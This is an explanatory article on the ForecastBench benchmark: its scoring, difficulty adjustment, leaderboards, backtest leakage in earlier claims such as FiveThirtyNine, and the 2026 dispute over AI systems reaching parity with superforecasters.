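# ForecastBench and the dispute over whether language models match superforecasters

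## How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is a benchmark, or standing test, of how accurately artificial intelligence (AI) systems predict events. Every two weeks its organisers publish yes-or-no questions that nobody can yet answer, collect probabilities from language models (the AI systems behind chatbots), and score those probabilities as events settle the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run the benchmark since 2024. A grant from Open Philanthropy funds it until at least mid-2027, according to the paper that introduced it, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025).

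In July 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) put 200 of ForecastBench's questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a long record of unusual accuracy. It still ranks AI systems against the superforecasters' answers from that survey. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a post FRI published in July 2026, put several AI systems level with them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Much of the dispute depends on which questions the benchmark includes, what information each forecaster sees, and which of three leaderboards a result comes from.

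### Probability forecasts and the Brier score

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely an event is. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 0.7 chance of winning an election expects events with that probability to happen about seven times in ten. The forecast isn't necessarily wrong if the candidate loses, so judging accuracy requires many questions.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the ForecastBench paper, has contributed most to the study of who forecasts well. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed about the most basic facts of how the cold war was going. Tetlock went on to collect and score such analysts' forecasts. He later co-led the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence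 research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The project called its most accurate 2% each year "superforecasters".

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For one question it is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.9 to rain tomorrow, 0.3 to a cut in interest rates and 0.6 to a home win in a football match. It rains, the central bank does not cut rates and the home side loses. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, and their average is about 0.153. Answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. More than three quarters of the total error comes from the football match, and if the forecaster had given the home side 0.95, the squared error on that question would have been 0.90.

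Squaring the gap also means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. If a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 1 gives 0.30 and reporting 0.5 gives 0.25, both of which are worse. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. FRI now also adjusts scores for the difficulty of each question, and in March 2026 it moved its leaderboards to a rescaled version called the Brier Index.

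### One round from start to finish

Each round starts with a question bank that FRI's software updates every night at midnight UTC. The bank holds market questions and dataset questions. Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where crowds already trade or vote on the answers. FRI prefers questions with a lot of active trading because they tend to be better written. The software creates dataset questions by filling in fixed templates from public data series. These series come from ACLED (a database of armed conflict and protest), DBnomics (a collection of official statistics), FRED (the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis), Wikipedia and Yahoo! Finance. A language model sorts the questions by topic and removes the poor ones.

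When Karger and colleagues described the question bank, it held 2,060 market questions and 4,375 dataset questions. Of the total, 3,220 came from ACLED, so about half the questions in a simple random draw would have been about riots and protests. FRI therefore aims to draw equally from each source, and then evenly across topics within a source.

One market question in the first round, from Metaculus, was whether the Cavendish variety would fall below half of worldwide banana exports in any year up to 2034. A dataset question in the same round was whether the average temperature at the weather station in Abbeville, northern France, would be higher on a given later date than on the day forecasts were due.

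Each question comes with a freeze value, which is a number FRI records on the day it builds the question set, and a short explanation of that number. For a market question, the freeze value is the crowd's forecast, which was 0.48 for the banana question. For a dataset question, it is the latest figure in the series, which was 17.95 °C for the Abbeville question.

FRI builds the question set about ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people when a round includes them. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, AI teams get the questions only when FRI publishes them at 00:00 UTC on the due date, and they must upload their forecasts by 23:59:59 the same day. The short window is meant to make the test harder to game, and the number of questions makes it impractical for a team to answer them by hand.

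The freeze value is stale by the due date, which makes it less accurate on market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, compared the freeze value with the crowd's price on the due date for 3,175 resolved market questions. The freeze value had a Brier score of 0.0843, against 0.0767 for the later price (lower is better). An entrant who looks up the current price therefore starts with better information than FRI provides.

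A market question takes one forecast, the probability that the answer will be yes. A dataset question takes up to eight, one for each horizon: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, then one, three, five and ten years. Some horizons can be much easier than others. The Abbeville question, with forecasts due on 21 July 2024, covered both 17 January 2025 and 21 July 2025. Forecasters could answer confidently for the January date because January is colder than July, but they couldn't use the season to predict the answer for the July date. The last date is 19 July 2034, seven years after the current grant ends.

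Scoring also runs every night. When a forecast horizon comes due, the software compares the forecasts with the latest published figure, and if the source later revises its data, the software updates the resolution. Market questions can stay open for years. Under the 2024 rules, FRI gave open questions a provisional score, the squared difference between the forecast and the crowd's forecast from the previous day, and replaced it with a final score once the site declared an answer. Karger and colleagues defend the provisional score by arguing that crowd forecasts move closer to the truth as the closing date approaches. However, a forecaster who correctly disagrees with the crowd looks inaccurate until the crowd's forecast moves closer to theirs or the question closes.

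In the 2024 design, when an entrant skipped a question, FRI filled in 0.5 for dataset questions and the crowd's forecast on the due date for market questions. The second rule was generous, as the paper acknowledges, but it meant that a team gained no advantage by merely scraping the market sites. The rules seem to have become stricter since. According to Dominus, as of August 2026 an entry must cover 95% of the questions to appear on a leaderboard, and any missing forecast counts as 0.5.

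### From 1,000 questions to 500

The first version of the benchmark was larger, with 1,000 questions per round for language models. It was also harder in one respect, because half of those questions combined two others. For a pair of events A and B, a model had to give four probabilities: both happen, only A, only B, or neither. A pair of dataset questions had eight horizons, so it required 32 forecasts.

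The pairs were meant to test whether models understood how events affect each other's likelihood. If A and B are unrelated, the chance of both is the product of their separate chances, so 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.10. Multiplying would mislead for related events, such as a record high for the US stock market and a US recession. FRI never asked people the combination questions because expert forecasters are expensive.

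By October 2025, when FRI relaunched the benchmark, a round had 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions, with no combinations. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives examples from the round of 28 September 2025. A dataset question asked whether riots in the Philippines over a 30-day period ending in December would exceed their average over the previous 360 days. A market question, from Manifold, asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The relaunch also opened the benchmark to outside teams, who do not have to reveal how their systems work.

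Every question still has a yes-or-no answer, which excludes much of what professional forecasters do, such as estimating a growth rate or dividing probability among several parties in an election. In July 2026 FRI announced that in the autumn it would revise the dataset questions, run a new round with superforecasters, and add quantile questions. Forecasters answer a quantile question with a value instead of a probability, such as the weekly change in a share price that they think has only a 5% chance of being exceeded.

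### Why the answers cannot leak

Most tests of language models use a fixed list of questions with known answers, and those answers can end up in the training data of later models. This problem is especially serious for forecasting tests built from past events. For example, *Will a nuclear weapon go off in 2023?* tests a model's forecasting only if its training data ends before 2023.

Such a test on past events is called a backtest. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) uses one. Its questions are posed as of an earlier date, so researchers can score the forecasts immediately. One question, dated 1 July 2026, asks about British economic growth in a quarter for which the statistics office published its first estimate on 13 August. Researchers can stop a model from searching for later news, but they cannot remove what it learned in training, so each question must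 be dated after the model's training data ends. Karger and colleagues doubt that anyone can be sure when the training data ends. Developers' estimates usually describe the main phase of training, and later phases may add newer material.

ForecastBench avoids the difficulty by asking only about events that have not happened when forecasts are due, so no training set can contain the outcomes. FRI does not accept forecasts on questions that have already resolved. Some questions can still be easy. The September 2025 round included a question on whether fighting between India and Pakistan would kill or wound 100 uniformed personnel between 2 June and 30 September. Forecasts were due two days before the period ended, so a forecaster who had followed the news could have been nearly certain of the answer.

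### The three leaderboards

Asking about the future delays results, so FRI publishes an early ranking alongside its main ones. The three leaderboards differ in which entries they accept and which results they count.

| Leaderboard | Who may enter | What the system has to work with | What counts | When a new entry appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Models as released | The question and, for dataset questions, the freeze value; no crowd forecasts, no tools | Dataset and market questions | After 50 days |
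| Tournament | Any AI system, including fine-tuned or combined models | The question, all freeze values, and whatever search or tools the team adds | Dataset and market questions | After 50 days |
| Preliminary | New entries on their way to the tournament leaderboard | The same as for the tournament | Resolved dataset questions only | After 225 have resolved, usually about 10 days |

The baseline leaderboard tracks the performance of the models themselves. FRI gives each model one of two standard prompts. One asks directly for a probability, and the other, the scratchpad prompt, first leads the model through written reasoning. Because the prompts stay the same, a newer model's better score should reflect the model rather than more skillful use of it. FRI has told Dominus that it plans to retire this leaderboard.

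The tournament leaderboard tracks the best forecasting systems anyone can build, and it is the main basis for the claim that language models match superforecasters. FRI also enters its own models, with the crowd's forecast included in the prompt, and some of them largely copied that forecast. The superforecasters also saw the crowd's forecast on all 90 market questions in their set, and some mentioned the market price in their written reasons. To calculate the overall score, FRI averages the scores for each of the two question types separately, then takes the mean of the two averages. Market questions therefore count for half the overall score even when far fewer of them have resolved.

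FRI chose a 50-day wait because its analysis found that it needs about that much data to estimate a system's accuracy reliably. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, first took part in the round of 31 August 2025 and was due to join the leaderboard on 20 October. After 50 days, only the 7-day and 30-day forecasts from an entrant's first round have come due. Rankings can still change after that. According to FRI figures reported by Dominus, only about 70% of the entries in the top quarter on market questions at that point stay there.

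The preliminary leaderboard gives up more certainty to rank systems sooner. It has no market column and no overall score. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raises this as an objection to headlines based on the leaderboard. A system can therefore rank above the superforecasters there within two weeks of its first submission, before FRI has ranked any of its forecasts on elections, wars or a landing on Mars.

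## The FiveThirtyNine claim and the first human comparison

On 8 September 2024 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, announced that it had built a superhuman forecasting bot. The same month, Karger and colleagues posted ForecastBench's first results, in which superforecasters were clearly more accurate than any language model. CAIS had tested its bot on past events, while ForecastBench used questions about future ones, and much of the argument that followed was about whether tests on past events can be trusted.

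### What the Center for AI Safety claimed

CAIS named the bot FiveThirtyNine after FiveThirtyEight, the forecasting site Nate Silver founded. Silver had recently said in an interview that superhuman AI forecasters were 15 or 20 years away, and Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) offered the bot as a rebuttal in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*.

The bot used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with a set of prompts and no further training. The prompts told the model to behave like a superhuman forecaster and to write search queries about the user's question. The model then summarised the key facts from the articles it found, listed reasons for and against the event, and weighed each one. It gave a tentative probability, allowing for the tendency of news to be negative and sensational, and checked it before giving a final one. The bot gave Trump a 52% chance of winning the 2024 election.

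To measure accuracy, the team ran the bot on 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. They limited its searches to articles published before a set date and relied on GPT-4o's October 2023 training cutoff. The bot's accuracy was 87.7%, plus or minus 1.4 points, and the Metaculus crowd's was 87.0%. Phan and colleagues do not define accuracy. If it is the share of questions on which a forecaster gave the actual outcome more than a 50% chance, the crowd got 154 questions right and the bot got about 155, which is effectively a tie.

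They argued that a bot that ties with a crowd is "superhuman" because crowds are themselves mostly superhuman. They acknowledged that the bot was worse than people in some respects. It did poorly on events that were very recent or about to be settled, gave a probability even when the question made no sense, and missed anything that appeared only on X. Its probabilities were also not always consistent with each other. They compared it to image classifiers, which researchers call superhuman on the ImageNet test even though doctored images can fool them.

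Within days, FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, published a detailed critique titled *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. It proposed a stricter standard, under which a superhuman forecaster must consistently beat the crowd on a large number of randomly chosen questions. One reader objected that this standard was unfairly high because the crowd outperforms almost everyone in it. FutureSearch replied that a few people forecast about as well as the crowd, so the standard should not be much lower.

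*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested newer models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models had better Brier scores than the crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. Even a bot that did match the crowd could therefore be much worse than the best human forecasters.

### Leaks in the backtest

Most critics doubted that the bot had matched the crowd, because answers can leak into a backtest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) later catalogued the ways this happens.

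News sites often update an article without changing its date. One of the team's own examples was whether Israel would attack Iran before 1 May 2024, which they scored as a no. A critic searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" and limited the results to pages dated before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022, but its text included updates from 19 April 2024. The critic also found that the bot's code did at least check for tags showing when a page was last updated, though such tags may not be reliable.

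FiveThirtyNine also filtered out articles with obvious signs of later information. Paleka and colleagues consider this filter imperfect, both because some leaks get through and because it removes articles that could have misled human forecasters. A discarded article may have pointed towards the wrong answer before it was updated, and a forecaster working at the time would have read that earlier version.

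Search rankings are harder to fix because the order of results can reveal later events even when every article is old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology ranked prominently, though few people searching for a city of that size in 2018 would have wanted its virology institute. If Israel had attacked Iran, older articles predicting an attack would probably have risen in the rankings too, and a bot that read the top results would have seemed to foresee the attack.

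The model's training data may also have included some of the answers. Danny Halawi, an AI researcher, found that GPT-4o could name Mike Johnson as Kevin McCarthy's successor as speaker of the US House of Representatives. Johnson took over at the end of October 2023, and one of the Metaculus questions was on this subject. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since training data "up to October 2023" might cover the whole month. However, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) says the model apparently had information about an earthquake in November 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o that its training ended in November 2023, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They add that this could have been a guess, because the press was already discussing the visit in October.

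Backtests can also leak answers through the choice of questions. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the question is already settled can deduce that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in an earlier dataset of Halawi's had resolved early in this way. They checked four question sets for this problem, but not FiveThirtyNine's.

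These examples don't show how much leakage improved the bot's score. Another objection applies even without leakage. The bot's raw Brier score in the team's technical report was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. It fell to 0.0934 only after the team applied Platt scaling, which in its simplest form multiplies the log odds of every forecast, log(p/(1 − p)), by a constant. With a constant of √3, for example, 0.7 becomes about 0.81 and 0.3 becomes about 0.19. This helps a forecaster that is usually on the right side of 50% but too cautious. The team did not rescale the crowd's forecasts, and FutureSearch suggested that a fair test would treat both alike.

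### Halawi's rerun

The most direct evidence against the claim is a rerun that Halawi posted on X. He ran the team's code, including its prompts and search, on 324 other questions, all of which opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141.

Halawi's questions were harder for the crowd too, which scored worse on them, so the bot's 0.195 is not directly comparable to its original 0.0934. The gap between the bot and the crowd is more informative. The bot was ahead of the crowd by about 0.002 in the original test and behind by 0.054 on Halawi's questions, where its lead over someone who always answers 50% was slightly larger than that deficit. Halawi's test was also a backtest using the same search, so any leaks through search results could still have helped the bot.

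Some readers found the result so bad that they wanted someone else to check the method or repeat the experiment. That seems reasonable, since Halawi published it in a thread, not a paper. Dan Hendrycks, who heads CAIS and co-wrote the announcement, defended the word "superhuman" in online comments, and one of the authors said the team had screened for leaks more rigorously than critics assumed. Metaculus staff invited Hendrycks to enter the bot in the platform's live contest, where leakage is impossible, and offered to pay to run the model.

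Halawi and FutureSearch both had a stake in the dispute. Halawi is a co-author of ForecastBench, which exists partly because its authors distrust backtests. FutureSearch disclosed at the start of its critique that much of its own work would be obsolete if simple wrappers around language models could forecast at a superhuman level. It also withdrew an accusation that the team had compared the bot with five random users instead of the full crowd, after readers pointed out that it had misread the report. Readers can judge the leakage examples without trusting either critic, but they have to rely more on Halawi's word for the rerun.

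Using the bot also raised doubts. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked it about Próspera, a charter city in Honduras. It gave a 35% chance that at least 1,000 people would live there in 2027 and the same chance of 100,000 in 2028. A few absurd answers like these suggest that the bot wasn't reasoning carefully about growth rates, though it could still be accurate on average.

FiveThirtyNine was one of four systems that FutureSearch criticised, all from papers published that year. In another of the papers, Tetlock and his co-authors claimed that the median forecast of 12 language models was equivalent to that of a human crowd. They tested only 31 questions and counted Brier scores as equivalent if they differed by no more than 0.081. The crowd scored 0.19, so always answering 50%, which scores 0.25, would also have counted as equivalent. Halawi's own system scored 0.179 against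 a crowd's 0.149. FutureSearch considered his paper the best of the four but thought its summary was too flattering. The company concluded that AI systems might well beat experienced forecasters but were very unlikely to be close to the crowd or to the top 2% of Metaculus users.

### The July 2024 survey

Unlike these papers, ForecastBench made a large comparison on questions that nobody could yet answer. Forecasts were due on 21 July 2024, and both groups of people answered questions from the same set of 200.

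Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each person had an hour to answer 20 randomly chosen questions and explain their reasoning, about three minutes per question. Every question received at least 40 forecasts, with an average of 49.

The 39 superforecasters had nine days and started alone, also with 20 random questions each. About halfway through, the researchers let them see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss the questions, and answer as many more as they liked. Each question received at least three forecasts and an average of eight. The random assignments alone would have produced only about four per question, so roughly half the forecasts were on questions the superforecasters chose themselves.

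Karger and colleagues scored each group's median forecast on each question. They tested 17 language models under several set-ups, some with news articles and some with the freeze values, which for market questions are the crowd's forecasts. The scores below cover horizons of up to 180 days, with 422 forecasts on dataset questions and 76 on market questions. Scores for market questions that were still open are provisional.

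| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with freeze values | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o with news and freeze values | 0.162 | 0.105 | 0.133 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without freeze values | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

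Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by Anthropic, was the best model and did about as well as the public. The superforecasters did better, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times if they and Claude were equally accurate (p < 0.001). The 95% confidence intervals for the two scores overlap, at 0.076 to 0.116 for the superforecasters and 0.099 to 0.146 for Claude, but the p-value comes from a more sensitive test that compares the two on the same questions. A question that surprises everyone raises both scores, so it has less effect on the difference between them.

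The two human groups are harder to compare, because superforecasters had far more time and could learn from each other. Members of the public spent three minutes on each question, and their median forecast was still as accurate as the best model's. Critics of FRI's later results argue that even giving superforecasters nine days understated their ability.

Models did even worse on questions that combined two events. People had forecast only the individual events, so the researchers multiplied those probabilities as if the events were independent, which if anything understates human accuracy. On the larger set that included these questions, superforecasters scored 0.076, the public 0.096 and the best model, GPT-4o, 0.130.

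This result bears on FiveThirtyNine only indirectly. In a review that covers the bot, Metaculus staff have since cited ForecastBench's standings against claims that AI matches superforecasters, but Karger and colleagues did not test FiveThirtyNine itself. They tested GPT-4o, the model behind it, and supplied it with news. It trailed the superforecasters by 0.037. News did not help Claude either. Given freeze values, Claude scored 0.127 with articles and 0.122 without. A different search system or better prompts might have done more, but the survey does not suggest that adding news to GPT-4o was enough to match the best human forecasters.

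### A stronger backtest

In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), from a team at the hedge fund Bridgewater, reported a system that did match the superforecasters on these questions. The team benefited from newer models, but it also built a much more elaborate search. Ten agents research each question independently, each choosing its next search based on what it has found. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements among the ten and runs more searches to settle them. Finally, the system applies Platt scaling to the forecast.

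The system scored 0.1076 on the July 2024 questions, against 0.1110 for the superforecasters, a difference too small to be statistically meaningful. The same superforecaster forecasts scored 0.096 in the ForecastBench paper. The superforecasters' two scores seem to differ because Alur and colleagues averaged over all 498 forecasts, most of them on dataset questions, while FRI gives each question type half the weight. With equal weights, the scores are about 0.094 for the system and 0.096 for the superforecasters, so the two are nearly tied under either method.

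Alur and colleagues also addressed the complaint about rescaling. They applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' forecasts, and their system still scored better, even with the constant that gave the superforecasters their best score.

This was still a backtest, but the team measured its leakage in more detail than CAIS had. A language model checked the search results for signs of later information, and the researchers reviewed 502 of its judgments by hand. The model caught 16 real leaks, missed 9 and raised 65 false alarms. The researchers used this review to estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained leaked information. They then rescored a simpler version of the system. Its Brier score rose from 0.1159 to 0.1161 when they removed every flagged forecast, and to 0.1166 when they set the forecast to 50% on every question with five or more flags.

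Those changes are smaller than the system's lead over the superforecasters, so leaks the checker could detect probably don't explain the result. But the checker looked for later information in the text of search results, so it would miss a leak in which an old article ranks highly because of later events.

The system also had the market prices, as the superforecasters did. Without those prices, its score on market questions rose from 0.075 to 0.085, compared with 0.074 for the superforecasters. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, it scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111.

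To rule out leakage altogether, the team ran the system on open markets in August 2025, without giving it the prices. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. The system scored 0.100 on those and the market scored 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to show which is more accurate, and no superforecasters took part.

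## Scores, leaderboards and the 2026 parity result

In July 2024 superforecasters and language models answered the same questions, so their Brier scores were directly comparable. As of July 2026 FRI had not collected new superforecaster forecasts for the benchmark, and the systems that now rank near the superforecasters have answered none of the 2024 questions. Comparing plain Brier scores across different questions would be misleading, because a forecaster who happens to get easy questions looks skilled. When FRI relaunched the benchmark in October 2025, it therefore began ranking forecasters by a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which accounts for how hard each question was. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) later found that differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores on one set of ForecastBench questions.

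### Adjusting for difficulty

For market questions, FRI measures difficulty by how wrong the market was. If f is the forecast, m is the market price on the day forecasts were due, and o is the outcome (1 or 0), the adjusted score is

(f − o)² − (m − o)² + C

The constant C, or anchor, is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions. Adding it back puts the result on the usual Brier scale, where always answering 50% scores about 0.25.

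Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to an event that the market puts at 0.9, and the event happens. The forecaster's squared error is 0.04 and the market's is 0.01, a difference of +0.03. Another forecaster gives 0.6 to an event that the market puts at 0.4, and it also happens. That forecaster's error is 0.16 and the market's is 0.36, a difference of −0.20. The second forecaster gets the better adjusted score despite having the larger error. According to Dominus, FRI's rationale is that a forecaster should rank above the market only by outperforming it.

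Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' own scores, using a method called two-way fixed effects. It treats each Brier score as the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and some random error:

bᵢⱼ = aᵢ + gⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here bᵢⱼ is forecaster i's Brier score on question j, aᵢ is the forecaster's general level of error, and gⱼ is the question's difficulty. FRI finds the values of a and g that best fit all the scores, then subtracts gⱼ from each score and adds back the average difficulty.

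Suppose system A scores 0.10 on question 1 and 0.20 on question 2, while system B scores 0.15 on question 2 and 0.30 on question 3. B's plain average is worse, at 0.225 against 0.15. But B did better by 0.05 on question 2, the only question both answered, so the method adjusts for question 3 being harder and ranks B ahead.

That ranking depends entirely on question 2, and the comparison with superforecasters has a similar weakness. On dataset questions, a chain of older models connects the superforecasters to today's systems. Some models answered both the 2024 questions and some later ones, and newer models answered some of the same questions as those models. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in the ranking falls as this overlap shrinks. The method also assumes that a forecaster's accuracy stays constant, which is doubtful for a language model whose knowledge is getting older.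 FRI drops models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff, presumably for this reason.

FRI tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true accuracy it knew. According to Dominus, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

The overall score still gives the two question types equal weight. By August 2026 the superforecaster median had 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset forecasts, counting each horizon separately. Each market question therefore affected the overall score about nine times as much as each dataset forecast did.

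### The Brier Index

Brier scores are hard to read because they are in squared units. In March 2026 FRI switched its leaderboards to the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Perfect foresight scores 100, always answering 50% scores 50, and being certain and wrong every time scores 0. A forecaster who gave 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that did not would score 70.6.

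A forecaster who gave 51% to everything that happened and 49% to everything that did not would be on the right side of every question but would score only 51, so the score is not the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right.

FRI originally stated that the index, like the Brier score, was strictly proper, meaning that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Two readers pointed out that this was wrong, and Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds added a correction to *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* on 5 March 2026. On a single question the index is 100 × (1 − |f − o|), where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects 58 points for reporting 70% and 70 points for reporting 100%, so exaggerating raises the expected score. This incentive shrinks quickly with more questions.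 In FRI's example with ten independent questions, the forecast with the highest expected score was very close to the honest one, and the leaderboard uses hundreds of questions. FRI converts to the index only after averaging, so the conversion does not change anyone's rank.

### Why the superforecasters' score fell

The superforecasters' market score illustrates the calculation. According to Dominus, their Brier score on the 57 resolved market questions was 0.0830, and the market's was 0.1003. The difference is 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173, so they were more accurate than the market. Adding the August 2026 anchor, 0.0769, gives 0.0596. The square root of that is 0.244, which gives an index of 75.6.

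In April the same forecasts had an index of 80.3. Only the anchor had changed.

| Superforecaster median, market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference from the market's Brier score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Anchor | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Adjusted Brier score | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The anchor rose by 37% because markets did worse on the newly resolved questions than on the earlier ones. This lowered every forecaster's index on market questions. It also made the same gap in Brier score look smaller on the index, because the square root compresses differences between larger numbers. A forecaster whose Brier score was 0.02 worse than the superforecasters' would have trailed them by about 4.5 index points in April and 3.8 in August.

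Index scores from different dates are therefore a poor guide to progress. The AI company Cassi's best market score rose only from 75.8 in April to 76.6 in August. Without the anchors, its April entry was about 0.002 worse than the market, and its newer entry was 0.022 better. That improvement is larger than the superforecasters' lead over the market.

### Standings from October 2025 to July 2026

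At the relaunch in October 2025, the superforecaster median led with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best model, at 0.101. The public median, second a year earlier, had dropped to 22nd. Bastani and colleagues called the superforecasters' lead modest, since models had improved by more than that between GPT-4 (0.131) and GPT-4.5. Several newer models had already joined the benchmark, but GPT-4.5 still beat them, partly because it repeated the crowd forecasts it was given on market questions. Another OpenAI model, o3, did best on dataset questions.

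In January 2026, two entries from outside teams tied for second place, ahead of FRI's own runs of GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. One was a preview of Grok 4.20 from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its method was simple. The model could search the web and X and run Python code, and xAI averaged eight of its forecasts. The other entry, from Cassi, used a more elaborate method.

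The table puts the overall scores on the same scale by converting the October and January Brier scores to the index.

| Date | Superforecaster median | Best AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 71.5 | 68.2 (GPT-4.5) |
| January 2026 | 70.8 | 68.1 (Grok 4.20 preview, tied with Cassi) |
| March 2026 | 70.6 | 67.9 (Cassi, tied with Grok 4.20 preview) |
| 20 April 2026 | 70.9 | 67.9 (Cassi) |

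The gap stayed at about three points for six months. The leaderboard always lags behind the systems teams are currently running, because new entries have a 50-day wait. Cassi's leading entry in April had made forecasts in October and November 2025, so the steady gap does not mean AI forecasting had stalled.

Models passed the superforecasters sooner on the preliminary leaderboard, which counts only dataset questions, but the rankings there were less stable. According to Good Judgment, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, and only one still did by April. According to FRI, AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

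The first AI score above the superforecasters' on market questions came later, on 29 June, according to Dominus. It belonged to an entry called Cassi-2026-05-10. If the name gives the date of its first forecasts, Cassi took the lead exactly 50 days later, on the day it became eligible.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* appeared on 2 July, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) responded two weeks later with its parity announcement. FRI reported that four systems, one from Cassi, two from xAI and one from Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median on the tournament leaderboard. On market questions, Cassi and an anonymous entry ranked above that median. FRI considers this significant because market questions often concern one-off events that call for judgment, while dataset questions reward looking up figures and base rates,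 which suits language models.

Seventeen entries also ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, and a team called Torchcast held the top three places. FRI expects many of the seventeen to keep their lead on dataset questions when they reach the main leaderboard, though most of Google DeepMind's early leads in March did not last.

One of the announcement's caveats was that the comparison with 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment made this its main objection eight days later in *Not So Fast*.

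On 11 August Cassi still led on market questions, by 76.6 to 75.6. FutureSearch reported that month that its own agent also ranked ahead of the median superforecaster on ForecastBench. In November, Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) cited FRI's July post as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Alexander estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind specialised systems and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year.

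### How Cassi's system works

Cassi has described its method only in outline. The system first breaks a question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them. It retrieves material through Tavily, a search service for AI systems, and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date. Several models (o3 and GPT-5 in the first entry) then make forecasts. Another model reads their reasoning and produces a final probability.

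Market questions have one more step, which Cassi calls crowd adjustment. The system compares its forecast with the market price, and if the two differ a lot, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. In January the version with this step scored nearly 0.01 better than the version without it. At that time the best AI systems trailed the superforecasters by 0.017, so the improvement equaled more than half of that gap.

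Unlike the Bridgewater team, Cassi does not rescale its forecasts, because it found that current models are already well calibrated. FRI says the system's architecture was much the same in July, with better data sources and better ways of gathering and combining information. Neither Cassi nor FRI has said how much each change contributed.

### What the p-values can show

FRI's claim of parity relies on a bootstrap test, which repeatedly samples the resolved questions, with repeats allowed, to see how much the gap between two forecasters depends on which questions came up. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's systems and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the tested direction 41% of the time.

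A high p-value, such as the 0.41 here, can mean that two forecasters are very close in accuracy or that there is too little data to separate them. It is not the probability that they are equally accurate. On market questions, Cassi's adjusted score is 0.0047 better than the superforecasters', but the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' score extends about 0.017 on either side. The data are consistent with a real advantage for either one.

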